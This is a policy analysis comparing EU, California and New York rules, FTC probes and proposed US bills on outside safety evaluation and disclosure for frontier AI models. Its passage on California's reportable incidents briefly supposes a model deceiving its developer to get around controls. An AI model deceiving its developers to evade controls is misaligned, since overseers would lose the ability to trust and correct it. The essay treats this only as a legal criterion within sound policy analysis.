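Trade secrets stay confidential in proceedings that may lead to a fine. But the Commission can require a short, publishable description of each passage a company wants blacked out, which is more than METR's redaction statements usually give. It can also release material despite a company's objection if the public interest is strong enough. No such case has tested these rules yet. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November.

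### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

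A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must include summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were (DLA Piper, 2025). A system card can serve as this report. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California requires this disclosure to the public, while the EU requires it to regulators.

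SB 53 does not require a company to use outside evaluators. A company that used none can comply by saying so. A company that did use them must describe their involvement, but the law gives the evaluators no right to publish their own findings. According to a California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement. Huxiu describes an Illinois measure that relies on yearly outside audits.

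Companies can black out trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also regularly send the state nonpublic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks. Davis Polk explain that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and share enforcement with the Attorney General. The main differences between the three sets of rules are these:

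| | EU Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required by the code, with two exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
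| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes the shorter incident deadline. New York lawmakers originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but cut them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million, so the states' penalties would matter mainly for the bad publicity.

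California's list of reportable incidents is narrow. Most entries involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. A break-in that hurts nobody would probably count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. The state keeps individual reports confidential and, from 2027, will publish a yearly anonymised summary.

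In New York, members of the public as well as developers can report incidents, but the public can't sue under the act, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information.

Both states forbid misleading statements about these risks. California bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can penalise a company that breaks its published framework.

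In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project tried to use this part of the law, accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. The dispute was largely about what the framework meant, so clear wording exposes a company to more complaints than vague wording does.

### Misleading claims about ordinary products

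Most outside tests of consumer chatbots don't concern catastrophes, but general consumer law can still apply to what companies say about these products. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choice. Leaving out a fact can also be deceptive if the omission makes a published claim misleading. If a company tested ten equally safe versions of a chatbot and advertised only the luckiest result, the number would be genuine, but the FTC could argue that the advertisement was misleading. It would have a much weaker case against a company that advertised no result.

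The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. It sent them formal demands on 14 October, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also wants marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

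The FTC also planned to send demands to "third-party AI organizations". If these include contracted evaluators, the FTC could obtain findings that the evaluators' contracts forbid them to publish. But the FTC generally keeps documents it obtains confidential while it investigates, so the public may learn of the findings only if the agency brings a case or publishes a settlement. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

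State attorneys general enforce similar laws. State lawsuits over ChatGPT and Grok in November 2026 draw on outside tests, and research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate is helping Oregon's case against OpenAI. A test on ordinary accounts can give a state grounds to sue before it sees any company records. If the case continues, the state can usually demand those records, though a judge may seal them. The company's lawyers can also question the testers about their prompts and definition of "harmful". This would test both sides' evidence more closely than an exchange of press statements does.

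European regulators have also used an older law against Grok. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Proposals and the gaps they would close

The current proposals address different problems, and a country could adopt several of them together.

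| Proposal | Gap it would close | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Audits with deep access | Outsiders can't check claims that rest on secret evidence | Readers would still depend on the auditor's summary |
| Federal incident investigator | The company under investigation sets the scope and supplies the records | Nothing happens until after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act | No federal regulator can evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones | No binding federal safety standards |
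| MONITOR Act | Companies can release an advanced model without approval | The public may not see the evidence behind an approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators enter a company only when invited | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Statutory safe harbour | Unaffiliated evaluators risk bans and lawsuits | Testers get no internal records, and companies need not fix anything |

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence and compare its practices with accepted standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers who knew the level could judge how much to rely on an auditor's approval. At present, a system card can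 use "external testing" to describe either a week of questioning a model or a month of work inside the company.

The team that studied the attack on Hugging Face worked on terms agreed with OpenAI. A federal incident investigator with subpoena power could have demanded the records that those terms left out and questioned the staff who let the tests continue in June. The usual model for such a body is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. It publishes its findings but can't fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Similar limits might make AI companies more candid, though victims would have to build their own case.

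Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $7.5 million, compared with $1 million in California.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three other major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the fewest firm requirements. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside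 the companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others.

Permanent evaluators could see models that a company uses internally and never releases. Unlike METR, they would not depend on the company to invite them back. But a government evaluator can disclose as little as one under an NDA, so the law would have to specify what evaluators publish and when.

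The safe harbour is the only proposal in the table mainly for people who test public products without permission. A statute could protect them from the developer and, unlike a company's promise, from others whose rights a test might affect. It would need to define good faith, and the EU code's conditions on personal data, public safety and disclosure are a reasonable starting point. The statute should also protect testers from account bans.

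### Objections and replies

The objection about cost is strongest for small companies, and lawmakers have partly answered it. California and New York reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU code reduces some duties for smaller firms. The cost is minor for the largest developers. The outside team at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, which is 0.08% of that $500 million threshold. A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. If every large developer needed a deep audit next year, some would probably get a superficial one from whoever was available.

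Companies also understandably worry about leaks, because someone who can copy a model's weights could give them to a competitor or a hostile government. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, and the EU checks its experts' security arrangements before appointing them. However, the EU can switch off logging, which keeps the company from learning which tests are coming but also from tracing a leak. An independent custodian could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

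Political pressure on testers is the hardest problem for the three bills. An official who can block a release could favour a friendly company or punish one that criticises the government. The US government's sudden decision to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 shows how much a single official finding can harm a developer. Courts can correct some abuses, but slowly. A better protection would be to publish the method and results, with dangerous details removed, and let private evaluators repeat the test. States and other countries would also keep their own powers, so no single agency's decision would be final everywhere.

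Some critics of disclosure laws expect companies to produce the required documents but change little in practice. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, California may be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little. Minimum standards would help with vague promises, and unannounced checks of raw records would help with false reports. Even a weak law has some value, however, because a false statement that once only embarrassed a company can now bring a penalty.

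### Would any rule force out a bad result?

In the earlier example, the evaluator's contract lets OpenAI keep secret that a model gave dangerous medical advice in 20 of 200 conversations before OpenAI fixed the problem. SB 53 would not require OpenAI to disclose the result, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover bad medical advice to individuals. The RAISE Act probably would not either. The EU code might require OpenAI to report the result to the AI Office if it counted as a systemic risk to public health, but not to publish the evaluator's account. The FTC could act only if OpenAI had made a misleading claim, such as that outside testers had found no problems with medical advice.

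Now suppose the 20 answers gave serious help with a biological weapon. The result would clearly belong in the EU report. California would also require OpenAI to summarise the results of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose that outsiders took part. But the summary could say testers found weaknesses and OpenAI then fixed them, without giving the figure of 20 in 200 or naming the evaluator. If the summary said testers had found nothing of concern, California could penalise OpenAI for misleading the public.

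None of these rules would force OpenAI to publish the evaluator's own report in either case. Audits and resident government evaluators would make more people aware of the result, but it would become public only if the law required it. The incident investigator would not be involved, because there would be no incident. An ordinary safe harbour would protect the evaluator from punishment for testing but would not release it from a contract it had signed.

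A narrower rule would work better. Lawmakers could apply the EU code's 30-business-day limit to tests before release, counting from when the company learns of a finding. They could also make a contract unenforceable if it forbids publication after the 30 days end. The evaluator could then publish the failure rate, the version tested and the fix, while keeping any instructions for making a weapon secret.
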